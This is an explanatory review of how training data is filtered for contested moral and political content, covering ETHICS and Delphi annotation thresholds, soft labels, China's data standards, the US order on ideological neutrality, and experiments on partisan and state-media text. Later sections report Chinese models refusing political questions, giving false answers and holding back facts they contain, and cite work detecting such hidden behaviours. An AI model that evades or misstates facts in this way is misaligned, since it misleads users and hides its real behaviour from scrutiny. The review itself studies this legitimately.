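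Maini and colleagues trained one model only on text that scored 0. After further training on mathematics problems, it complied with 43.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 percent for a model trained on everything. Adding rewritten versions of text that had scored 1 to 3 lowered the rate to 33.6 percent, and adding refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20 percent. In one rewrite, a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a child and a parent about racism. The subject stays in the corpus, but its explanation now comes from a language model.

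It is hard to write a policy that a model can apply well, even when few people dispute the aim. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove information about weapons of mass destruction. A model that followed a written policy did best on artificial test documents, but adding it to the real filter made the filter worse. The researchers suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt and easier to convey through labelled examples. However, outsiders can read and dispute a page of rules more easily than a set of labelled examples.

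### Who writes the rules

Developers or researchers wrote all these policies. The Swiss team behind the open model Apertus consulted the public more than most, surveying 163 Swiss residents about the charter of 11 principles it had written. According to *Apertus*, an average of 97 percent of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. The principles are broad, though, and people who agree that AI should prevent harm may disagree about whether a given answer is harmful.

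The team had a model score possible answers to prompts by how well they followed the charter, rather than using the charter to delete web pages. A language model picked out training questions whose answers depend on a person's ideology, and the team added prompts from two other datasets, for a total of 72,698. This classifier's labels matched those of volunteers 73 percent of the time. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 percent of the questions, so people disagreed even about which questions were controversial.

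Commercial developers often publish less about their training data than about the finished model. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the kinds of content Google's policies aim to stop the model from producing, but it describes filtering only personal and other sensitive information out of the training data.

A censor can also use a filter that accepts any written list. Ngo and colleagues warned that someone could use their filter to remove opposing views. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could aid censorship, adds that filtering public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. A government wanting to remove criticism of itself could use Cohere's method and replace the four phrases.

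## Dropping moral examples on which annotators disagree

Cohere's researchers had to write down the views they wanted to remove. A developer who uses an agreement threshold doesn't need such a list, because the annotators' disagreement determines which examples to delete.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used this method to build ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgements. Crowd workers wrote most of the scenarios, and other workers relabelled them. The level of agreement required to keep an example depended on the type of question.

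| Type of question | Who labelled it | Rule for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment, duties and short everyday scenarios | 5 crowd workers | At least 4 agree |
| Character traits shown in a scenario | 3 crowd workers | All 3 agree |
| Which experiences are more pleasant | 7 crowd workers | A majority agrees with every comparison |
| Long everyday scenarios | Reddit users, with at least 100 votes | At least 95% of the votes agree |

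The long scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

The researchers excluded some contested material before any vote. They avoided asking for scenarios on divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and they removed Reddit posts that were highly political or sexual. They report how many examples remained but not how many the thresholds removed.

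Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they were not interested in having models classify ambiguous moral dilemmas. This is a good reason to leave such dilemmas out of a test, which needs an answer key. If ETHICS had included capital punishment and treated the majority's answer as correct, a model would have lost marks for siding with the minority. The researchers also considered the dataset too small to teach a model ethics, though others later used part of it for training.

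They did keep about 1,000 Reddit posts on which the vote was close to even, and used them to test whether models were less confident about disputed cases than about clear ones. Three models trained on the clear cases scored 56, 58 and 69 percent, where guessing would score 50. The models were small by today's standards, but their training also included no examples on which they should have been unsure.

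### Where the annotators lived

The annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. For the questions about pleasant experiences, the researchers told workers to answer as a typical American would.

As a check, Hendrycks and colleagues asked people in India to relabel the short everyday scenarios in the test set, with ten annotators for each. The Indian majority agreed with the dataset on 93.9 percent of them. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings rather than different values.

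This is some evidence that the remaining examples are uncontroversial in both places, but the check was easy to pass. All these scenarios had already met the agreement threshold with Western annotators, and the check used only the majority answer of ten Indian annotators, so a six-to-four split counted the same as a unanimous answer. The Indian annotators also didn't write the scenarios, so a question that divides people in India but rarely comes up in the United States, such as whether to marry outside one's caste, might never have entered the dataset.

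*JETHICS* (2025) describes a Japanese dataset that covers the same five areas of ethics and also excludes examples on which annotators disagreed. Two datasets built this way in different countries could give opposite labels to the same act, even though the annotators within each country all agreed.

### Five annotators and two groups

Suppose two groups give opposite answers to a moral question, and the larger group makes up a share p of the annotator pool. A developer draws five annotators at random and keeps the question if at least four agree. The probability of keeping it is

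P(keep) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁵ + 5(1 − p)⁴p

The first two terms cover the draws in which the larger group outnumbers the smaller by five to zero or four to one. The last two cover the draws in which the smaller group outnumbers the larger by the same margins.

| Split in the pool | Questions kept | Kept questions with the larger group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 37.5% | 50% (equal groups) |
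| 60 to 40 | 42.4% | 79.5% |
| 70 to 30 | 55.9% | 94.5% |
| 80 to 20 | 74.4% | 99.1% |
| 90 to 10 | 91.9% | 99.9% |

When the annotator pool splits 80 to 20, the developer keeps about 74 percent of such questions, and over 99 percent of those carry the larger group's answer. A plain majority vote among five annotators would keep every question and give the larger group's answer 94 percent of the time. The threshold therefore removes about a quarter of the disputed questions, including most of those the smaller group would have won.

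When opinion on the questions is evenly split, 37.5 percent of them stay in the dataset, and chance decides which answer each one gets. The dataset might then include one act labeled wrong and a nearly identical act labeled acceptable. Using more annotators reduces this problem. If eight out of ten must agree, only 11 percent of evenly split questions stay in.

Recruiting more annotators from the same pool won't reveal disagreement between that pool and the rest of the world. Imagine two countries of equal size. In the first, 95 percent of people think a man who moves his widowed father into a care home has done nothing wrong, and in the second, 95 percent think he has done wrong. If a question is kept only when at least four of five annotators agree, a developer who recruits only in the first country will keep this one 98 percent of the time, almost always with the label "not wrong". A developer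 who recruits equally in both will keep it 37.5 percent of the time, though the countries disagree just as much in either case. The rule detects disagreement only among the annotators, so a label may seem acceptable to every side when only the annotators have accepted it.

### The data behind Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model trained to judge everyday acts. For example, it rates helping a friend as good but helping a friend spread fake news as bad. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines 1.7 million judgements from earlier datasets, with their labels unchanged.

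The Norm Bank includes short scenarios from ETHICS, which were selected under the four-out-of-five rule, but they make up only about 1 percent of it. Nearly nine tenths comes from Social Chemistry, a dataset in which crowd workers wrote rules of thumb about situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories. Delphi can label an act as up to the individual, but it gives the same label to trivial acts such as eating apples, so the label doesn't distinguish questions that divide people from questions hardly anyone cares about.

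Of Social Chemistry's 137 annotators, 89 percent were white, 7 percent were Black, and 94 percent had lived in the United States for at least ten years. If a developer kept only the examples on which at least four of five such annotators agreed, an opinion held by 7 percent of the pool would account for about one in 8,500 of the remaining labels.

Delphi matched the crowd workers' judgements on 92.8 percent of new examples from the Norm Bank. It was less accurate on customs the workers were unlikely to know. It correctly classified kissing on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but wrongly classified this greeting as fine in Qatar and eating with the left hand as normal in India.

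### Can moral judgements be averaged?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the whole project. They point out that the annotators were mostly white Americans, and that even a demographically varied group might not hold varied moral views. They also found that some judgements in the data aren't moral ones, for example that someone with a soy allergy shouldn't drink soy milk.

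Talat and colleagues' main objection would apply even to a perfectly representative pool of annotators. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues argue that averaging works there because an ox has one weight, which anyone can check. In their view, moral questions have no such answer, and the average opinion often just reflects the majority or the status quo. They give the example of discrimination against Roma people, which most of the population supports in some parts of Europe. Many Americans once accepted slavery, and people changed such views through dissent and debate, which a model that issues verdicts doesn't allow.

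They also reject the claim that Delphi merely reports what people believe. Answering "it's wrong" is a moral judgement, whatever the developer intended. A survey should include diverse, conflicting opinions, but a system that issues verdicts can't follow all of them without contradicting itself.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that the World Values Survey also publishes common moral opinions without endorsing them. They say Delphi is for research only and oppose using it to make decisions. They call the argument about contradiction philosophically mistaken, because moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They add that no dataset can represent every viewpoint, and that even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they used to test Delphi, excludes the views of people who support slavery.

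The reply about contradiction is sound as a point about method, though Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't reconcile conflicting judgements the way those philosophers require. The comparison with a survey is weaker. The World Values Survey reports results by country, showing where opinions differ, but Delphi gives a single verdict on an act, without showing whether 55 or 95 percent of the annotators would have agreed. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), a later version of the critique, argues that anyone who offers such a model as a way to describe opinion should compare it with established methods such as surveys.

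Jiang and colleagues take no position on whether moral truths exist, but they note that someone who believes in them could expect the average of many judgements to approach the truth, as it does when people guess the number of marbles in a jar. Averaging works only if people's errors mostly cancel out, and a prejudice that most annotators share won't. They accept that crowdsourced judgements carry shared prejudices, and they recommend correcting them with principles of justice. When they tested their model, Delphi, on statements of human rights for 213 social groups, it wrongly rejected 1.3 percent of the statements overall and 6.1 percent of those about groups defined by social or economic status, such as homeless people.

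In the later paper *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe the model as predicting the judgements of US participants. They concede that absolute value neutrality may be impossible, but argue that learning from many people's examples reduces the influence of the researchers' own values. This probably does give researchers less influence than writing the rules themselves would, but they still choose whom to ask.

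### Keeping every answer

When the Delphi team trained an improved version, Delphi+, they kept conflicting answers in the training data instead of settling on a single label for each question. They collected at least three people's answers to each of 78,131 questions that the public had put to Delphi. Wrong answers on the human rights test fell from 1.3 to 0.68 percent, but the new questions were largely about gender, race and other identities, so their subject matter may explain the improvement better than the conflicting labels do.

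Other researchers have built datasets to preserve disagreement. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents safety ratings of conversations between people and a chatbot. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the larger DICES collection, reports that 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with an average of 72 responses to each question. The data include each rater's country, age group, gender and education.

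With 72 responses, a researcher can estimate how opinion divides, not just guess which side is larger. If 20 percent of a population considers an answer unsafe, a sample of that size will usually put the figure between 11 and 29 percent, while a sample of five could easily put it anywhere from 0 to 40 percent. Comparing countries is harder, because if half the responses come from Americans and half from Indians, the gap between them on a single question has to be over 20 percentage points before it clearly exceeds chance.

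*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a survey of 1,500 people and their ratings of language models' answers. Its builders sought out value-laden and controversial subjects, which the ETHICS team had avoided. They included samples that match the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States, and linked every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. A developer can therefore calculate different groups' preferences before deciding how to combine them. This pool is also limited, because all the participants spoke English.

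Neither dataset settles whose ratings a developer should follow. If most American raters call an answer safe and most Indian raters call it unsafe, the developer has to follow one group's ratings, give different answers in the two countries, or tell the user that people disagree.

### Training on disagreement

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, concludes that majority votes typically default to a Western, white, male perspective. "Western" and "white" fit Delphi's data, but whether "male" fits depends on the pool, since 55 percent of Social Chemistry's annotators were women.

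Majority votes can also produce inconsistent labels, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out. Suppose Ann and Bob consider jokes about a politician's weight hateful, while Carl, Dina and Eve don't. If Ann, Bob and Carl label one such joke, the majority label is "hateful", but if Carl, Dina and Eve label a similar one, it is "harmless". A model trained on the majority labels then gets opposite labels for similar jokes, even though each person labeled consistently.

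One solution is to train a model to predict each annotator's answers separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree. Another solution is a soft label, the share of annotators who gave an answer, like the averaged ratings behind Perspective. The model's training error for an example is then

error = −[q log m + (1 − q) log(1 − m)]

where q is the share of annotators who called an act wrong and m is the probability the model gives to "wrong". The error is lowest when m equals q. If three out of five annotators call an act wrong, a soft label trains the model towards 60 percent, while a majority label trains it towards certainty. The ETHICS rule would delete the example.

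*Perspectives in Play* (2025) cites studies in which soft labels worked well for detecting stereotypes, misogyny and abuse. But *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments across several dialects, found that models trained on soft labels matched annotators better on contested comments and worse on unanimous ones. These models also treated more comments as contested than the annotators did, and were only slightly better than a simple word-counting method at telling contested comments from unanimous ones. Predicting individual annotators' labels didn't reliably identify contested comments either.

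Modelling each person also helps some people more than others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested several such methods on a large collection of datasets and found that they generally work better for annotators who tend to agree with others. The methods are therefore worst at predicting people with unusual views, whom a majority vote already ignores. Having more answers from a person did not significantly improve the predictions, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not be enough to fix this.

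Large language models can overstate a majority's view even when nobody applied an agreement threshold to their training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses tests based on the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger models chose much as people did on average, but where people's answers varied, the models made nearly the same choice every time.

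### Mistakes and minority views

The best defence of an agreement threshold is that annotators make mistakes. Suppose everyone in a pool holds the same view, but each annotator misreads the question or presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time. Under the four-out-of-five rule, the developer keeps 92 percent of the examples, and about one in 2,000 of those has the wrong label.

But a pool in which 10 percent of people sincerely disagree would produce the same figures. The votes on one question can't show whether a dissenting answer is a slip or an opinion.

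Answers to many related questions can distinguish consistent dissent from carelessness. If ten questions concern the same issue, a consistent dissenter will disagree with the majority on all ten, while fewer than two in 1,000 careless annotators will do so on five or more. To make this comparison, a developer must record who gave each answer, as PRISM does. Sap and colleagues' finding that annotators' beliefs predict their ratings of racist posts also suggests that some disagreement is not carelessness, because random mistakes would not correlate with beliefs.

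Some methods for correcting mistakes treat disagreement as a sign of error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites work on combining labels from annotators of unknown expertise. If such a method measures expertise by how often an annotator agrees with the others, it will give less weight to careless annotators, but also to careful ones with unpopular views.

Researchers can also reduce mistakes before any vote. The ETHICS team made workers pass a qualification test before writing scenarios. The team suspected that idioms explained the Indian mismatches but did not test this, which it could have done by rewriting those scenarios in plainer English and asking again.

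People who share the same values may also disagree because a sentence is ambiguous. Talat and colleagues found a Delphi example about "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", in which the cheeseburger could be the weapon or could belong to the victim. If annotators give reasons along with their labels, a developer can rewrite an ambiguous example instead of deleting it.

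## Government rules on ideological content in China and the United States

In the earlier cases, developers mostly decided what to remove. A company that offers an AI service to the public in mainland China must remove content that the government has listed. The US government has also listed ideas it objects to, but it applies its list to the behaviour of the models it buys and sets no limits on their training data.

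### What the Chinese rules forbid

China's main regulation on generative AI is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. It prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. It also requires providers to take measures against discrimination when selecting training data. The Measures exempt companies and researchers who don't offer a generative AI service to the mainland public.

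The government's stated purposes in the *Interim Measures* are to promote the healthy development of AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect citizens' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's translation.

National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003, sets out the detailed requirements for training data. It became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation published as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and which took effect on 1 November 2025. The drafters included a research institute of the police ministry, several universities, and companies subject to the rules, such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Both texts list the same 31 risks.

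| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
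| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical or financial information |

Developers in most countries try to keep some of this material out of their data, but "harming the national image" could cover an accurate report of a police beating. The standard doesn't define the phrase. Its assessment guidance has each company build a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group, and update it every week. Companies therefore choose most of the keywords for the categories the government sets.

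### Rejecting a whole source

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5 percent of the content falls under any of the first 29 risks, the company may not collect from that source. It must check again after collection, and the same limit applies. It must then filter the remaining data with keywords, classifiers or human checks.

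Suppose a Hong Kong news site has 10,000 articles, and a company judges that 400 of them harm the national image. It can collect the site and delete the 400. If it counts 600 such articles, it can't use any of the 10,000, even those on unrelated subjects such as football. The result also depends on chance, because the standard sets no sample size for this check. A site where 8 percent of pages are forbidden would pass a check of 100 random pages about 18 percent of the time.

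In the final test of the data, people inspect at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent of that sample must pass. A corpus with 5 percent forbidden items would almost always fail the human check, while one with 3 percent would almost always pass. The software check is less informative if a company reuses the keywords and classifiers that filtered the data, because they would miss the same items again.

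TC260-003 also banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Read literally, the ban would exclude Wikipedia, the reference corpus for many of the quality classifiers described earlier. The national standard doesn't repeat the ban among its requirements.

A model that avoids Chinese politics would also fail. Under TC260-003, companies need one set of questions the model should refuse and another it should answer. The second set covers China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample from the first set and no more than 5 percent of a sample from the second.

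It is hard to tell how strictly companies follow these rules. The standard is only recommended, as the "T" in GB/T indicates, but regulators use it when companies register their services. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group that translated it, doubts that its stricter measures are enforceable in such a competitive industry. There is some evidence of pressure on data, however. According to the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, quoted in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), the AI company Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for web crawling.

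### Word associations from a censored encyclopaedia

Censorship affects training data before an AI company filters it. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked since 2015, with Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopaedia that had 16 times as many entries. Baidu Baike's editors must register their real names, and reviewers check every edit before publication. Pages on national leaders may cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement" (the 1989 Tiananmen protests), the site returned an error.

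The researchers used word embeddings that others had trained on each encyclopaedia with the same algorithm. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. For each word t, they calculated

s(t) = mean cos(t, a) − mean cos(t, b)

where a stands for each of a set of positive words, b for each of a set of negative ones, and cos is the cosine similarity that DataComp's filter also uses. If "election" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the positive words and 0.20 to the negative ones, it scores 0.10. They grouped words by concept and divided the difference between the two encyclopaedias' average scores by the standard deviation. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

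They did this with two sets of words, one from themes in Communist Party propaganda, such as "stability" and "chaos", and the other from a general Chinese dictionary of positive and negative words. A minus sign means Baidu Baike's associations were less favourable than Wikipedia's.

| Concept | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
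| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

Fourteen of the 20 results were statistically significant in the direction Yang and Roberts had predicted. The result for dissidents on general words went the opposite way. The researchers think Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for their names to acquire clear associations. Wikipedia is far smaller, but it had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 dissidents. Censorship that deletes a subject may therefore leave a model with weak associations for it instead of negative ones.

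The researchers then trained programs that differed only in their embeddings to label news headlines as positive or negative. The programs that used Baidu Baike tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively, and those about people the Party praises more positively. Ratings of headlines about surveillance and social control showed no clear difference. The most accurate type of program showed smaller gaps on the democratic subjects than the simplest type, and its gap on elections could be due to chance.

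Overall accuracy was nearly the same with either encyclopaedia, at 83 and 82 percent for the best type of program. A developer choosing a corpus by its benchmark score would not have noticed the political difference. Wikipedia's associations also caused mistakes. One program that used them labelled a headline blaming freedom for "cancel culture" as positive, while human readers labelled it negative.

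Comparing Baidu Baike with Wikipedia can't isolate the effect of censorship, because the two encyclopaedias have different editors, who know and care about different things. Yang and Roberts call Wikipedia only the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike.

### State media in open corpora

Governments also add text to the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long passages shared with newspaper articles that followed government scripts or with articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. It found matches in 1.64 percent of all the documents and in up to 24 percent of those that mentioned particular leaders or institutions.

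Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, because other sites copy the text. A developer who blocked state outlets by web address would therefore miss most of these documents.

To test the effect, the researchers took Llama 2, whose original training data included little Chinese, and trained it on additional Chinese documents. Training on 6,400 scripted articles made its answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democracy.

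This experiment shows that such text can change a model, but commercial models learn from far more varied data. Waight and colleagues tested commercial models by comparing their answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters, who saw both answers in the same language, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50 percent. OpenAI isn't subject to China's rules on training data, so those rules can't explain the gap. But people who write in Chinese may view China more favourably even without prompting from the state, which could also explain it.

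The researchers found a similar pattern across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's press, the more a model's answers in the local language tended to favour that country's government compared with its answers in English. This is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but they argue that state influence on training data best explains all of them together. The models were old by the time the study appeared, but Messing, a co-author, has since reported that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates.

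State media matter most in languages with little other text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb corpora for pages from state outlets, a category in which they included independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These outlets supplied 0.2 percent of Chinese-language pages, 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages and 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages. The Uyghur figure covers every government's outlets, not only China's, and 58.5 percent of the pages it counts came from outlets classed as state-controlled.

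In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, mainly because independent outlets' pages declined. Independent outlets fell from 0.22 to about 0.01 percent of English pages, while controlled ones rose from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent. State media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. Part of the trend also depends on how outlets are classified. The researchers applied 2025 classifications to every year, and these count Voice of America and its sister stations as controlled, which earlier editions did not. With the 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

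### Refusals added after pretraining

A model trained on text about the Tiananmen protests may still refuse to discuss them, because developers can later train it to refuse or add a guardrail. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10 and 60 percent of the questions, while the five from the United States refused at most 2.8 percent.

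The Chinese models' refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English prompts than they did from the American models' rates. Pan and Xu conclude that training data can't explain the whole gap between Chinese and American models, since censored text should mainly affect answers in Chinese. This is good evidence that the general Chinese web isn't the only cause. It is weaker evidence against deliberate filtering, because a company that follows the standard has to filter its English data too.

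The gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. But ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was developed in academia and released before the 2023 Measures took effect, and either fact could explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

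Some answers were wrong rather than missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A model might say this because its developers removed nearly everything about Liu from the training data or because later training steered it away from the truth, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

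Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, varied the setting of otherwise identical requests. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when a political activity took place in China than in a foreign or invented country. Requests to organise people drew more refusals than criticism did, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese censors, who often tolerate complaints but delete posts that could bring people together. Missing data is unlikely to explain this pattern of refusals, since a model that can draft an invitation to a rally in France can draft one for a rally in China. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know which stage of development produced it.

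Comparisons of models before and after later training give similar evidence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, one from before that training and one from after. The researchers made the two versions' internal activity match on harmless prompts, but it still differed sharply on sensitive questions about China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such difference. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that Chinese models often contain facts that they leave out of their answers, and that in one model family refusals fell to zero over three generations while answers moved closer to the official account.

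Refusals trained into one model can also end up in another model's training data. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that DeepSeek's R1 passed its evasiveness on to models that others trained on its outputs.

### The US order against "woke AI"

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

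Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless a user asks for such a judgement or users can readily find out about it.

The order justifies these rules by citing one AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while celebrating those of other groups. It says the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

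The order's definition of DEI extends well beyond inaccuracy, covering the suppression of facts about race or sex, discrimination on those grounds, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Many scholars use these concepts and many conservatives reject them, so the order takes a side in disputes a neutral model would have to describe. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities deeply concerning. For instance, a cautious vendor might make a model reluctant to explain research on racial bias, although the truth-seeking principle should discourage this.

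The agencies' instructions are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum of 11 December 2025. It restates the neutrality principle but omits "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memorandum exempts national security systems and does not require agencies to apply it to models obtained under free, open-source licences. Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force until 11 December 2027, when it lapses unless the budget office extends it.

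### What vendors must disclose about data

Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report biased answers, and a model, system or data card. These cards often summarise how a developer trained a model, but the Office of Management and Budget notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds. A vendor could therefore comply without describing its filters.

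An agency may request more information if it thinks the planned use requires it. The optional questions cover steps in pretraining and later training that affect factual accuracy, the types of output that safety filters block, and the results of the vendor's bias tests. They also cover training done abroad and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. They do not include a request for a list of deleted websites or removal rates by subject, and the memorandum sets no minimum score for neutrality.

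Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to revise those contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend them. The budget office's restraint is partly practical, because many agencies buy through resellers who know little about how a developer trained the model.

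### The same essays under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer has collected one essay arguing that Taiwan should declare independence and another arguing that systemic racism explains why fewer Black Americans own homes. The developer would probably have to delete the first as incitement to separatism to build a public chatbot in China, but could keep the second. It could train on both to sell a model to a US agency, but would break the neutrality principle if it deliberately made the model argue for either view unprompted and did not tell users.

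The US rule would also be lenient towards some filters that target opinions. Cohere's researchers published the four political statements their filter used to choose documents for deletion. A vendor that did the same could argue that users could readily see its judgement. Under the Chinese standard, publishing a filter's rules would not excuse a company for leaving forbidden content in its data.

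The two countries also enforce their rules differently. According to Pan and Xu, Chinese providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before release, and violations of the Measures carry penalties under several national laws. A US vendor that violates the order risks losing its contract and paying to remove its model, but only after a reasonable period to fix the problem. The order doesn't apply to companies that don't sell to the federal government.

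Both sets of rules may affect people they don't formally cover. Liu and colleagues found stronger refusals on Chinese subjects even in models that anyone can download, so people abroad can receive China's restrictions with the model. An American vendor may find it cheaper to sell one version to everyone than to build a separate one for the government.

If an American agency uses the optional questions, a company that sells in both countries has to disclose whatever it changed to satisfy Chinese regulators. The same question covers changes made for any government other than the federal one, which would include California's. The memorandum does not tell the agency to reject a model because of the answer.

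## What models learn when contested text is kept

A removal rate describes only the corpus. To measure a filter's effect on a model, researchers train several models on versions of a corpus with more or less of the disputed text, then compare the models. Most of these experiments concern hostile text, and only a few politics.

### Partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues further trained RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small language models from 2019, on partisan text. They used six collections of similar size, three of news (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three of Reddit posts (from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning forums). They had already removed hateful posts with a classifier, so most of the text was one-sided but civil, and a toxicity filter would probably have kept it.

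Feng and colleagues measured each model's politics with the political compass test, which converts reactions to 62 statements into a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes. The researchers mention complaints that the test has vague statements, unclear scoring and a libertarian bias.

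They then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false claims. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people and 87.8 on hate speech against Christians. The version trained on right-leaning news scored 88.8 and 89.6 on the same two measures. Models trained on left-leaning text were also stricter about false claims from right-leaning outlets than about those from CNN or the New York Times, and models trained on right-leaning text showed the opposite pattern.

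Combining the partisan models raised accuracy on false claims to 90.9 percent, from 88.6 percent for the best of them alone. Feng and colleagues credit the mix of perspectives, but combining models often helps regardless of their politics, and the researchers did not test a combination of models that shared a viewpoint. They also warn that filtering out political opinions risks censorship.

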